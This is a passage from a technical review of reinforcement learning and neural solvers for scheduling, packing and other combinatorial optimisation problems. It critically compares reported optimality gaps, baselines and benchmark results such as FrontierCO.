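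The gap also depends on flexibility, the number of machines that can run each operation. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) tested an agent on three sets of 40 instances with different flexibility. The agent's greedy gap was 13.9% with about 1.2 machines per operation, 10.1% with about 2, and 2.8% with between 2.4 and 6.7. The gap for a combination of MOR and SPT also fell, from 17.8% to 14.4% and then 6.1%. A poor choice probably does less harm when many machines can do the same work, because another machine can make up for it.

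Many agents for this problem can start an operation only if a machine is free at the current time. Such restrictions can make weak policies look better, as they do for random choice in the two-job example. But they can also rule out the optimal schedule, because waiting sometimes shortens a schedule. Xiao and colleagues argue that pruning actions in this way often leads to worse solutions and makes policies generalise less well. Their agent can choose any operation whose predecessors it has already scheduled. They also describe operations and machines with four features, whereas earlier methods often used more than 20. Removing half of the features from an earlier network did not worsen its results, so these agents probably do not fall short of the optimum for lack of input information.

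### Copying the best of many schedules

Corsini and colleagues trained a network for the ordinary job shop without rewards or a critic. For each training instance, the network samples 256 schedules and is then updated to make every choice in the shortest one more likely. They call this self-labelling because the network's own best schedule replaces a solved example. Training on 30,000 random instances took about 120 hours.

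They also applied the method to other networks, which helps separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The table shows the gaps on Taillard's instances for the best of 128 schedules. The 2023 network, by Zangir Iklassov and colleagues, was trained with a curriculum that controls the order of the training instances.

| Network | Training | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 network | Reinforcement learning | 17.3% |
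| 2023 network | Reinforcement learning with a curriculum | 10.5% |
| 2023 network | Self-labelling | 10.7% |
| Corsini and colleagues' network without attention | Self-labelling | 9.5% |
| Corsini and colleagues' full network | Self-labelling | 8.4% |

Changing the training of the 2023 network reduced its gap by almost 7 percentage points, while changing the network under the same training reduced it by about 2. In Berto and colleagues' comparison, the network mattered far more than the training. Neither factor is always the main cause of the gap, and an agent's result alone doesn't show which one is limiting it.

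Corsini and colleagues also trained their full network with PPO, and it learned more slowly and ended up worse than with self-labelling. They suspect that rewards for partial schedules are misleading because later choices can change which operations determine the makespan, but they leave the proof to future work. This explanation would fit the routing result in which an agent rewarded after every leg did far worse than one rewarded at the end.

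Corsini and colleagues also ran randomised versions of the dispatching rules 128 times. At each step, these pick at random from the three operations with the highest priority.

| Method | Taillard, one schedule | Taillard, best of 128 | Demirkol, one schedule | Demirkol, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPT | 27.4% | 17.2% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| MWR | 19.5% | 15.0% | 29.4% | 24.5% |
| MOR | 20.1% | 14.5% | 33.7% | 28.8% |
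| Learning to Dispatch | 27.1% | 20.5% | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| 2023 network with curriculum | 14.9% | 10.5% | not reported | 19.0% |
| Self-labelled network | 13.4% | 8.4% | 20.3% | 14.0% |

The best randomised rule, given 128 attempts, comes close to a single schedule from the self-labelled network (14.5% versus 13.4% on Taillard's instances, and 20.4% versus 20.3% on Demirkol's). When the network also gets 128 attempts, it is ahead by about 6 percentage points on both collections. That lead is a better measure of what the network has learned than its lead over a rule that runs once.

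With 512 samples, the network had a gap of 12.7% on Taillard's 30×20 instances. This is slightly better than the 13.1% that Tassel and colleagues reached on the same ten instances, and it required no training on them.

### Comparisons with CP-SAT

CP-SAT, the constraint solver in OR-Tools, searches for better schedules and can prove when one is optimal. In tests by Corsini and colleagues, it ran for up to an hour per instance and had an average gap of 2.0% on Taillard's instances and 3.5% on Demirkol's.

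The first figure is probably a little too high. For the 50×15 instances, Corsini and colleagues list a gap of 3.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, which would mean all ten instances had almost exactly the same gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Improvement Heuristic for Job Shop Scheduling* (2022) gives 0.0% for this size, with an average solving time of 0.4 hours. With that value, CP-SAT's average gap on Taillard's instances would be 1.6%.

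Gu and colleagues compared CP-SAT with a network trained on one of their AutoPref objectives. Each time in the table is their total for a problem size divided by 100, the number of test instances of that size.

| Size | Network's gap to CP-SAT | Network's time | CP-SAT's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 3.0% | 0.4 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 15×15 | 7.6% | 0.7 seconds | 5.9 minutes |
| 50×20 | 7.6% | 4.5 seconds | 2.2 hours |

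On 10×10 instances the network saves hardly any time. On larger ones it is hundreds of times faster than CP-SAT, but it wouldn't necessarily find better schedules given equal time. CP-SAT may find a good schedule early and spend the rest of its time making small improvements or proving optimality. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Corsini and colleagues report how good CP-SAT's schedule was when the network finished. The primal integral would help to answer this.

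The best hand-designed competitor that Gu and colleagues tested had gaps of 4.1%, 8.1% and 7.7% at the three sizes, so the new objective brought only a modest improvement. They also retrained the network with self-labelling and got a gap of 55.5% on 15×15 instances, whereas Corsini and colleagues' own network had a gap of 6.5% on Taillard's instances of that size. The networks and instances differ, but such a large discrepancy suggests that something went wrong in the retraining, so the result doesn't show that the new objective is far better than self-labelling.

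The result is clearer on very large instances, where the network finds better schedules in less time. On Taillard's 100×20 instances, the self-labelled network with 512 samples had a gap of 2.1%, compared with 3.9% for an hour of CP-SAT. On instances with 200 or 500 jobs generated by Corsini and colleagues, the network's schedules were on average up to about 1.5% shorter than CP-SAT's, and took between half a minute and six minutes to compute instead of an hour.

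Gu and colleagues found something similar for flexible flow shops, where all jobs pass through the same stages and each stage has several machines. With 100 jobs, their network's makespan was 1.7% below CP-SAT's, and it took 1 second per instance compared with CP-SAT's 143. CP-SAT's schedules were not optimal, so the network's true gap is unknown, as with GLOP's negative gaps in routing.

### Learning from random schedules

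Van Remmerden and colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and never tries out its own. One would expect better schedules to make better training material. They tested this on flexible job shops with four sources of data for the same 500 instances:

- dispatching rules, with 16 schedules per instance
- a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good schedules, with 200 per instance
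- both of these together
- random valid choices, with 100 schedules per instance

Coverage in the table is the number of different state–action pairs in the data, relative to the number for the dispatching rules. A state–action pair is a particular choice in a particular situation. The gaps are averages over all test sets and three training sizes.

| Training data | Gap of the source itself | Coverage | Agent, one schedule | Agent, best of 100 |
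|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 14.1% | 1.0 | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.7% | 3.0 | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| Both | 6.7% | 4.0 | 11.3% | 5.9% |
| Random choices | 28.2% | 7.7 | 10.7% | 5.9% |

The agent trained on the worst schedules performed best. Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this to those schedules covering a wider range of choices. The agent learns to predict the final makespan after each choice, so it can combine the good beginning of one schedule with the good ending of another. It can also learn from bad choices if the data include their outcomes. As a precaution, the training method assigns low values to choices that are missing from the data. A genetic algorithm's final schedules resemble one another, so they leave out many good alternatives, which the agent then undervalues.

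The argument depends on two properties of scheduling. First, the reward at each step is minus the increase in the makespan so far, so the rewards add up exactly to the real objective. Second, every schedule has the same number of steps, so random choices always produce a complete schedule. In many video games, by contrast, a random player loses before reaching the later stages.

Van Remmerden and colleagues tested the argument by removing these properties. When they gave each schedule a 10% chance of ending at every step, the gap of the agent trained on random data rose from 11.6% to 39.1%, the largest of the four. At that rate, only about one schedule in 200 would get through 50 operations. When the agent instead received the whole reward at the end, its gap rose from 11.6% to 13.7%, level with that of the agent trained on dispatching rules and larger than those of the other two. Partial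 rewards therefore helped here, which is some evidence against Corsini and colleagues' suspicion about them.

Another dataset combined the genetic algorithm's schedules with schedules from dispatching rules that chose at random 20% of the time. Coverage rose to 8.4, and the agent's gap was 10.5%, about the same as with purely random data. Random choices therefore seem to help because of their variety rather than their randomness. Across eight datasets, higher coverage went with smaller gaps (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the schedules' average quality had no clear relationship to the gap.

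The evidence that random data is better is weaker. Random data ties with the combined data on the best of 100 schedules. On single schedules it leads by 0.6 percentage points, but the results for the combined data vary by 1.3 points between training runs. On the smallest training size, all four sources gave nearly the same result. The sources also differ in the number of schedules, which affects coverage. A safer conclusion is that poor training schedules do little harm if they are varied enough.

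In the same experiments, Van Remmerden and colleagues trained an agent to imitate the random data. The best of 100 schedules from this agent had a gap of 13.2%. A perfect imitator of random choices would choose at random, so the best of 100 random schedules would probably have a similar gap. The 28.2% in the table would then be the gap of a single random schedule, although the paper describes it as the best solution from the random source.

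If random schedules have a gap of about 28%, they are far closer to the optimum than random tours of 50 cities in routing, which have a gap of 358%. The agent's single schedule, with a gap of 10.7%, then has a random-normalised score of only about 62%.

Van Remmerden and colleagues also trained their agent on ordinary job shops, using only random schedules of 10×5 instances. With 100 samples, its gap was 11.7% on Taillard's instances and 21.6% on Demirkol's. It beat all of Corsini and colleagues' randomised rules on Taillard's instances, but randomised SPT did slightly better on Demirkol's, with a gap of 20.4% from 128 attempts.

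## Packing: instances built so that the optimum is known

On large scheduling problems, researchers usually compare agents with the best schedule anyone has found. In packing, they can create instances with a known optimum by cutting a full container into the items to be packed.

### Knapsacks, bins and containers

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In bin packing, the goal is to fit every item into as few bins as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on Item-Compatibility Graphs for One-Dimensional Bin Packing* (2026) gives an example with items of sizes 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 and bins of size 11. Two bins are enough, one for 2 and 9 and the other for 1, 4 and 5. If the agent instead combines 1, 5 and 2, which total 8, the 4 doesn't fit with them or with the 9, so the agent needs a third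 bin.

In three-dimensional container packing, the agent packs boxes, usually into a single container. Its score is utilisation, the share of the container's volume that the boxes occupy.

All of these problems have offline and online versions. An offline agent sees every item from the start and chooses the packing order. An online agent sees only the current item, has to place it before the next one arrives, and can't move it later. *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes lookahead packing, where the agent sees a few upcoming items but must pack them in order, and buffered packing, where it can choose among a few waiting items.

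### Cutting up a full container

Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, describe a generator that starts with one item filling the whole container. It repeats three steps until it has enough items:

1. Pick an item at random, with larger items more likely.
2. Pick one of its dimensions at random, with longer edges more likely.
3. Cut the item in two at a random point along that edge.

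The agent receives the pieces without their original positions. Because the original arrangement filled the container, the best possible utilisation is exactly 100%.

In this example, a two-dimensional container 4 units wide and 3 high is cut vertically down the middle. A horizontal cut divides the left half into a 2 × 2 square and, on top of it, a strip 2 wide and 1 high. A vertical cut divides the right half into two columns, each 1 wide and 3 high. The agent receives the square, the strip and then the columns, and lowers each piece from above without turning it.

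The agent fills the container if it puts the square against a wall, the strip on top of the square and the columns beside them. If it instead puts the strip on the floor beside the square, only 2 units of height remain above the strip, so neither column fits. Utilisation is then 6/12, a gap of 50% from the optimum.

The masked random policy has three possible positions for the square and three for the strip, which makes nine equally likely combinations. Three fill the container, four leave room for only one column (75% full), and two leave room for neither (50% full). The average is 77.8%, so the policy has a gap of 22.2%.

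Laterre and colleagues acknowledge that using only instances with a perfect fit introduces an "undesirable bias". If the container is instead a 3 × 3 square and every item is a 2 × 2 square, only one item fits, so the best packing fills 44% of the container. Measured against a full container, a perfect agent would have a gap of 56%. An agent trained only on perfect fits might also learn habits that don't help with ordinary items, such as always avoiding small empty spaces.

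### Ranked Reward

Laterre and colleagues' agent has to pack all the items so that the box enclosing them has the smallest possible surface area, or the smallest perimeter in two dimensions. The basic reward is the surface area of a cube with the same total volume as the items, divided by the surface area of the agent's box, so the reward for a perfect packing is 1.

A near miss can earn 0.96, which is hard to distinguish from a perfect score during training. Laterre and colleagues therefore compare each result with the agent's recent ones. In one version, the agent receives +1 if it beats the 75th percentile of its last 250 results and −1 if it falls short. The agent also uses tree search with 300 simulations per move.

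The baselines were tree search without a network, a hand-designed rule called Lego, a network trained on the known solutions, and the commercial solver Gurobi, but not a random policy. Gurobi found optimal solutions with 10 items, but with more items it sometimes barely found a valid packing within its five-minute limit. The agent did best on these larger instances.

Laterre and colleagues also tested the networks without search. In three dimensions, a version that compares results with the median raised the average reward from 0.807 to 0.902 with 10 items, and from 0.762 to 0.838 with 50. A reward of 0.838 means the box's surface area is 19% larger than ideal. A cube holds the most volume of any box with a given surface area, so the items must fill at least 77% of such a box.

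In two dimensions, the same version scored 0.953 with 10 items and 0.960 with 50, so more items don't always make packing harder. When the total area is fixed, a larger number of items means each is smaller on average, and small items are easier to fit into gaps.

### BinPack, FlatPack and Knapsack in Jumanji

Jumanji's BinPack also uses planted optima. The agent sees all the items and repeatedly chooses an item and an empty space to put it in. Utilisation fell as Bonnet and colleagues increased the number of items.

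| Items | Utilisation | Gap to the full container |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| 30 | 87.0% | 13.0% |

With 30 items, the agent could observe only 50 of up to 60 empty spaces, so it may have missed a few good placements. This limit can't be the main cause of the growing gap, because the gap had already grown ninefold with 20 items, when the agent could observe all 40 spaces.

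FlatPack is a two-dimensional version in which the agent can also rotate the blocks. Its optimum is a full grid, but Bonnet and colleagues don't report how much of the grid the agent covered. They give no figures for the random policy in any of the three packing environments.

The random baseline for Knapsack can be estimated from its 50 items, whose weights and values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the bag's capacity of 12.5. About 25 items of average weight fill the bag, and a random policy can usually add one or two light ones at the end. Its total value is therefore about 13.5, roughly a third below the optimum of 20.1. Kwon and colleagues' greedy agent was 0.65% below the optimum, which gives it a random-normalised score of about 98%.

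### Items that arrive one at a time

Balaji, Bell-Masterson and colleagues (2019), in *ORL*, trained a PPO agent at Amazon to pack items of random size into bins as they arrived. They compared it with two rules: Best Fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it, and Sum of Squares, which places items to keep the number of bins at each level of fullness roughly equal.

Even a planner who knows every item in advance may have to waste space. Suppose bins hold 9 units and items have size 2 or 3. Only 3+3+3 and 2+2+2+3 fill a bin exactly. If 80 of 100 items have size 2, twenty bins can hold 2+2+2+3, but the remaining 20 items of size 2 go four to a bin and leave one unit empty in each. The best possible packing therefore wastes 5 units, and with the same mix of sizes, this waste grows in proportion to the number of items. If half the items have size 3, the leftover items of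 size 3 can fill bins in threes, and the waste stays bounded.

Balaji and colleagues tested larger bins of 100 units with 1,000 items. With item sizes that can fill bins almost perfectly, the average waste was 49.0 units for the agent, 52.0 for Best Fit and 56.5 for Sum of Squares. They report no random or optimal baseline, but the total size of the items is rarely an exact multiple of 100, so even an optimal policy leaves about half a bin, or 50 units, empty on average. All three methods were therefore close to optimal, and the differences between them are about the size of the sampling noise.

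The agent's advantage was much larger on item sizes that make waste unavoidable. The agent wasted 880 units, compared with 1,314 for Best Fit and 2,091 for Sum of Squares. However, the size of this advantage is uncertain because the Best Fit figure doesn't match the stated item sizes of 4 and 9. Best Fit opens a new bin only when an item fits nowhere else, so it should leave at most 8 units empty in every bin but the last, or less than 800 in total.

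*OR-Gym* (Hubbs, Perez and colleagues, 2020) compared a PPO agent against simple rules and an exact solver on three versions of the knapsack problem. In the bounded version, the agent can take several copies of an item.

| Version | Agent | Simple rule | Optimum | Agent's gap | Rule's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, one of each item | 1,072 | 1,368 | 1,419 | 24.5% | 3.6% |
| Offline, bounded | 2,434 | 2,627 | 2,696 | 9.7% | 2.6% |
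| Online | 309 | 262 | 531 | 41.8% | 50.7% |

In the offline versions, the agent lost to a rule that takes the items with the most value per unit of weight. It beat the online rule, but that rule ignores value. The online rule tosses a coin at the start and then either accepts every item that fits or rejects items until the rejected ones would together have overfilled the bag.

The library also includes a problem of assigning virtual machines to servers. A masked agent's cost was 16% above the solver's, while the cost for First Fit, a rule that uses the first server with enough room, was 27% above the solver's. Without the mask, the agent learned to overload a server at once and take the 1,000-point penalty, because that ended the episode.

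### The best online policy

The online knapsack's optimum of 531 assumes knowledge of every item that will arrive. An online agent lacks this knowledge, so part of its 41.8% gap would remain even if it made the best possible decisions.

Suppose a bag holds one item and two items arrive in turn. The first is worth 6, and the second will be worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. Someone who knows the future takes the 10 when it comes and the 6 otherwise, for an average of 8, which is the offline optimum. Without that knowledge, waiting is worth only 5 on average, so the best policy is to take the 6. Even this best online policy falls 25% short of the offline optimum. An agent that always waits falls 37.5% short of the offline optimum but only 16.7% short of the best online policy, and better training could remove only the second shortfall.

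When the problem is small and the probabilities are known, dynamic programming can find the best online policy by working backwards from the last item. A container with dozens of boxes has too many states for this, so researchers often use the offline optimum as the benchmark instead. The competitive ratio, for example, compares the number of bins a method uses with the offline minimum. Verma, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Online 3D Bin-Packing*, report that their agent beat online heuristics on an empirical version of this ratio and on utilisation.

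Comparing an agent with a strong online method can show how much of the agent's gap is avoidable. In an inventory problem, Hubbs and colleagues compared their agent with a planner that knew future demand and another that knew only its probability distribution. The planner with perfect foresight earned an average profit of 547, the planner without it earned 508 and the agent earned 439. The agent fell 20% short of perfect foresight, while the planner without foresight fell only 7% short, so most of the agent's shortfall was avoidable.

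### Filling a container online

In *Online 3D Bin Packing with Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhao, She and colleagues trained an agent to pack a container of 10 × 10 × 10 units. Items were at most 5 units long in any direction and had to rest stably on the floor or on other items. Finding the optimum for a random sequence of items requires an exhaustive search, so they also made items by cutting up full containers, which ensures that the optimum is a full container.

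In both CUT-1 and CUT-2, the pieces arrive in an order that allows the perfect packing to be rebuilt. Lower pieces come first in CUT-1, while in CUT-2 a piece only has to come after those that support it. The order in the two-dimensional example (square, strip, column, column) is therefore possible in CUT-2 but not in CUT-1, where the strip would come last. The table shows average utilisation.

| Method | Random sequences | CUT-1 | CUT-2 |
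|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary rule (online) | 34.9% | 41.2% | 40.8% |
| BPH heuristic (online) | 35.4% | 51.9% | 49.2% |
| LBP heuristic (offline) | 54.7% | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| Agent (online) | 50.5% | 73.4% | 66.9% |

All four methods did better on the planted sequences, but the agent improved the most. It did worse than the offline heuristic on random sequences but better on both kinds of planted sequences.

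A full container is still an offline optimum here, but the agent doesn't know which pieces will follow, so even the best online policy would probably average less than 100%. The agent also played against 50 people, including 15 who stack pallets for a living. The agent averaged 68.9% and the people averaged 52.1%, but this comparison doesn't measure how close the agent was to the best online policy.

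Zhao and colleagues' later method, packing configuration trees (PCT), considers a limited set of candidate positions, such as the corners of empty spaces. In their 2025 paper, they report that PCT reached 86.0% utilisation with all six orientations allowed and no stability requirement. The best simple rule reached 70.6%, and choosing at random among all valid positions reached 38.6%. Like Kool and colleagues, they measure gaps to the best method tested, so they list PCT's gap as 0.0%.

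In one of their comparisons, the agent reached only 76.9% utilisation when it could choose any position in the container, although it could have made all the placements that gave 86.0%. Training therefore failed to find a policy at least 9 points better. *Spatial Heuristic Strategy based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing* (2026) still lists blind exploration and unstable training among the weaknesses of such agents.

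*SAR* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) largely removed this difference. Its agent, SAR, reached 89.0% when it considered every position and 88.8% with candidates from empty spaces. The table compares the agent with other methods on random boxes and on boxes from two Chinese delivery companies, JD Logistics and SF Express. DBL puts each box as deep, low and far left as possible, while MACS places boxes to preserve large accessible spaces.

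| Method | Visible items | Random boxes | JD | SF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 1 | 39.5% | 37.3% | 34.2% |
| DBL rule | 1 | 68.3% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| MACS rule | 1 | 63.0% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| PCT | 1 | 84.8% | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| SAR, best version | 1 | 89.0% | 83.0% | 78.3% |
| SAR, best version | 5 | 93.6% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| Learned offline method | 50 | 86.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% |

With one visible item, SAR leaves 11% of the container empty on random boxes. Its gap to the best online policy must be smaller than this, by an unknown amount. Letting SAR choose among five visible items raises its utilisation by 4.6 points on random boxes and 12.1 points on SF's boxes. Much of the apparent gap on SF's boxes therefore came from limiting the agent to one visible item, rather than from poor decisions.

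The offline method isn't a reliable upper bound either. It has access to 50 items, but SAR outperforms it with access to five items on all three sets, and with access to only one item on random boxes.

The random baseline depends on which positions it can choose from. When Lei and colleagues replaced SAR's choice of position with a random choice among the candidate positions, utilisation with three visible items fell from 90.6% to 62.9%. That is still far above the 39.5% from random placement, and most of the difference probably comes from the hand-designed candidates. SAR's random-normalised score, which is 0% at the random baseline and 100% for a full container, is 85% with a baseline of 39.5% and 75% with a baseline of 62.9%.

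Measured utilisation can also be too high. SAR divides the container into small cubes and counts a partly filled cube as full. On SF's boxes with five visible items, one version reached 89.3% on a coarse grid and 88.4% on a finer one, but it packed more boxes on the finer grid (21.7 versus 19.9). *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning Based Online 3D Bin Packing Spatial Strategy Optimization* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the number of packed items and reports a significant improvement in it over earlier agents. The rounding doesn't affect that number, but an agent that can choose among several boxes could raise it by favouring small ones.

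As in routing, the gap widens on instances unlike those the agent trained on. A SAR agent trained on random boxes reached 76.4% on JD's boxes and 72.3% on SF's. After further training on the companies' boxes, it reached 89.2% and 86.7%.

Long sequences cause a different problem. When Zhao and colleagues trained PCT directly on containers that hold about 1,000 small items, it filled only 56.4% of the space, compared with 69.8% for a simple rule. Utilisation rose to 81.2% when they divided the container into smaller regions and packed each one using a policy trained on smaller problems. The poor result therefore came from training on such long sequences, not from any difficulty in packing small items.

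## FrontierCO: the same methods on hard and very large instances

Much of the evidence on routing, scheduling and packing comes from random instances of moderate size. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its instances from public libraries and solver competitions. The largest is a travelling salesman problem with 10 million cities. The paper first appeared in May 2025 as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary ML-Based Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization*, and the version published at ICLR in 2026 covers the same eight problem types.

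### Eight problems and two test sets

Three of the problems are the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing and flexible job-shop scheduling. The other five are:

- maximum independent set: find the largest set of nodes in a graph with no link between any two of them
- minimum dominating set: find the smallest set of nodes such that every other node has a link to one of them
- capacitated facility location: decide which facilities to open and which customers they serve, at the lowest cost
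- capacitated p-median: choose exactly p facilities and assign customers to them so that the total distance is as short as possible
- Steiner tree: find the cheapest set of links that connects certain nodes, called terminals, passing through other nodes where that helps

Each problem has an easy set, which the best classical solvers now handle well, and a hard set of open or very demanding instances. The easy travelling salesman instances have 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and the hard ones have at least 10,000. Every solver gets one hour per instance. The reference solution is the best known, taken from the literature or competition results or, where those were missing or outdated, from a classical solver run for up to two hours.

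The "easy" label is doubtful for dominating sets. For both the easy and hard sets, Feng and colleagues picked the 20 instances on which Gurobi's best solution was furthest from its bound after an hour. The reference is Gurobi's solution after two hours, so Gurobi's gap of 0.00% on the easy set shows only that the second hour brought no real improvement. On the hard set, Gurobi's mean gap is 0.63%, with a standard deviation of 2.74 points. Those figures are consistent with a gap of about 12.6% on one instance and none on the other 19.

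One of the headline sizes is probably wrong too. The paper lists independent-set instances with up to 7,995,464 nodes, but they come from a 1993 competition whose largest graph of this kind has 4,000 nodes. A 4,000-node graph can have up to 7,998,000 links, so the figure is more likely the number of links.

### Why an average gap of 77% does not mean 4.3 times the cost

The score is the primal gap, and a solver that gives an invalid answer, runs out of memory or finds nothing in time gets 100%. If a solver's cost c is above the reference cost r, a primal gap of p means that

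c = r / (1 − p)

A primal gap of 77% on one instance therefore means a cost of 1/0.23, or about 4.3 times the reference. (For independent sets, where larger is better, it would mean a set 23% as large as the reference.)

The same conversion doesn't work for an average. LEHD, a neural network for routing problems, has an average gap of 77% on the 19 hard travelling salesman instances. Feng and colleagues report that it failed on at least one of them, but don't say how many.

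DIFUSCO, another network, has a mean gap of 69.04% and a standard deviation of 45.57 points on the same instances, which is what 13 failures and six tours with gaps of about 2% would produce. The set appears to contain six maps with 10,000 cities, the size on which DIFUSCO trained, so it probably solved those and failed on everything larger. If LEHD solved the same six, its average gap on them was about 27%, which makes its tours roughly 1.4 times as long as the reference rather than 4.3 times.

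A solver that fails can score worse than a trivial answer. For example, selecting every node always gives a valid dominating set. If the smallest dominating set contains a fifth of the nodes, this trivial answer has a primal gap of 80%, while a solver that runs out of memory gets 100%.

### Results by problem

The table shows the average primal gap of the designated classical solver and of the best neural solver on each set. The best neural solver often differs between the easy and hard sets.

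| Problem | Classical, easy | Classical, hard | Neural, easy | Neural, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | 1.5% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| Dominating set | 0.0% | 0.6% | 66.2% | 100% |
| Travelling salesman | 0.03% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 21.3% |
| Vehicle routing | 0.1% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 11.4% |
| Facility location | 0.0% | 0.01% | 3.2% | 55.4% |
| p-median | 0.5% | 0.3% | 42.9% | 100% |
| Flexible job shop | 0.0% | 0.01% | 12.8% | 1.0% |
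| Steiner tree | 0.0% | 0.5% | 14.0% | 13.1% |

LEHD's gap varies widely with the instances. Feng and colleagues cite a published gap of 0.72%, compared with 10% on their easy set and 77% on their hard set. They attribute the difference mainly to earlier studies that trained and tested networks on maps of the same size. That doesn't fit LEHD well, because Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, trained it on small maps and tested it on maps with up to 1,000 cities. On the easy set, unfamiliar layouts probably matter as well as size. Size is probably the main obstacle on the hard set, where the maps are synthetic and some have uniformly random cities like the training maps.

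LEHD's design makes size expensive. Unlike the attention model, LEHD works out the relations among the remaining cities again before every move. Feng and colleagues also compared solvers at their fast settings, with these results on three of the easy maps:

| Cities | LKH-3 | SIL | DIFUSCO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 | 0.70% in 0.2 s | 0.82% in 27 s | 4.25% in 3 s | 17.02% in 6 s |
| 5,915 | 1.43% in 2 s | 5.41% in 39 s | 3.31% in 52 s | 9.42% in 169 s |
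| 18,512 | 1.22% in 5 s | 5.56% in 41 s | 30.67% in 266 s | 29.64% in 79 min |

Between the last two rows the number of cities triples and LEHD's time grows 28-fold, which is close to cubic growth. At that rate, one tour of 10 million cities would take more than 20,000 years. (It is unclear how LEHD completed every easy instance within the one-hour limit in the main test, when a single tour of the largest map took 79 minutes here.)

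SIL, a more efficient network, has the smallest mean gap of the neural methods on the hard maps, at 21.3%. Its mean and standard deviation are consistent with three failures and a gap of about 7% on the other 16 maps. This inference is less certain than the one for DIFUSCO, because the paper marks no failures for SIL and prints the same standard deviation for LEHD.

On the dominating set problem, the two neural solvers ran out of memory on every hard instance. These graphs have between 1 million and 4.3 million nodes. A neural network represents each yes-or-no decision as a long list of numbers, so it needs far more memory than storing the problem does.

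The p-median failures probably have more to do with how the problem is formulated. All three neural methods guide a general integer-programming solver, and the usual formulation has one variable for each pairing of a facility site with a customer, or about 110 million variables for the smallest hard instance and 248 billion for the largest. The neural methods fail on every hard instance, while the specialised classical method has an average gap of 0.3%.

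Flexible job-shop scheduling is the exception, with neural gaps of only 1.0% and 1.5% on the hard set. These instances have 100 jobs each, according to the paper's appendix, so the machines are seldom idle and any reasonable order gives a makespan close to the busiest machine's total work. Zhang and colleagues' dispatching agent likewise came closer to the reference with 100 jobs than with 15. FrontierCO includes no random policy or dispatching rule for comparison, so the small gaps may be due more to the instances than to learning. The networks took only about a minute per instance, compared with an hour for CPLEX, the classical solver, but the paper doesn't report how good CPLEX's schedules were after a minute.

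The independent-set gaps are also smaller than they look. The hard graphs have planted optima, and in most of them the best set has between 50 and 59 nodes, so each missing node adds nearly 2 percentage points to the gap. The classical solver typically falls one or two nodes short of the optimum, and the networks fall three or four short.

### Solvers trained by reinforcement learning

Of the 16 neural solvers, including two Steiner-tree baselines, only five were clearly trained with reinforcement learning. LEHD and DIFUSCO learned from solved examples. The "RL" in RLNN, a solver for independent sets, stands for regularised Langevin, a sampling method. SDDS, which works on independent and dominating sets, is a borderline case because one of its training methods uses policy gradients.

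The table compares the five with solvers that trained in other ways on the same problems.

| Problem | Solver | Reinforcement learning? | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing | DeepACO | Yes | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Vehicle routing | LEHD | No | 2.0% | 100% |
| Vehicle routing | SIL | No | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Facility location | tMDP | Yes | 3.5% | 55.4% |
| Facility location | SORREL | Yes | 3.5% | 55.4% |
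| Facility location | GCNN | No | 3.2% | 55.4% |
| Flexible job shop | MPGN | Yes | 12.8% | 1.5% |
| Flexible job shop | L-RHO | No | 27.2% | 1.0% |
| Steiner tree | First baseline | Yes | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Steiner tree | Second baseline | No | 14.0% | 13.1% |

DeepACO's mean gap is 27.7% and SIL's is 11.4%, but DeepACO may have found better routes than SIL whenever it found any. Its mean and standard deviation are consistent with two failures out of ten and a gap of about 9.6% on the other eight instances. DeepACO also uses HGS to improve its routes, so the result isn't due to the network alone.

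The three-way tie on facility location almost certainly isn't a coincidence. An exact solver first works on a relaxed problem that allows fractional decisions. It then branches, repeatedly splitting the problem in two by forcing one of those decisions to be yes or no. The three learned policies choose which decision to branch on. A hard instance has 2,000 facilities and 2,000 customers, so there are 4 million possible customer-facility pairs. The solver probably used up the hour before branching could make a difference, and returned the same early solution under all three policies. If so, the 55.4% doesn't reflect what the policies learned. On the easy set, where branching could matter, the differences between the three are far smaller than the variation between instances.

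That leaves MPGN as the clearest test of a reinforcement learning policy's own decisions. It did better than L-RHO on the easy set and slightly worse on the hard one. Solvers trained in other ways also have large gaps, so FrontierCO gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning itself causes them. FrontierCO also has no reinforcement learning agent on its main travelling salesman test.

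The computation needed for training partly explains that absence. Luo and colleagues considered reinforcement learning impractical for LEHD because the agent must finish a whole tour before it receives a reward, and LEHD's repeated calculations make whole tours very demanding in time and memory. They instead trained LEHD on pieces of optimal tours. Any stretch of an optimal tour is the best route between its two ends through the cities on it, so one solved map supplies many examples. Still, large maps don't rule out reinforcement learning, as L2R's results on maps with up to 100,000 cities show.

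### The Steiner-tree experiment

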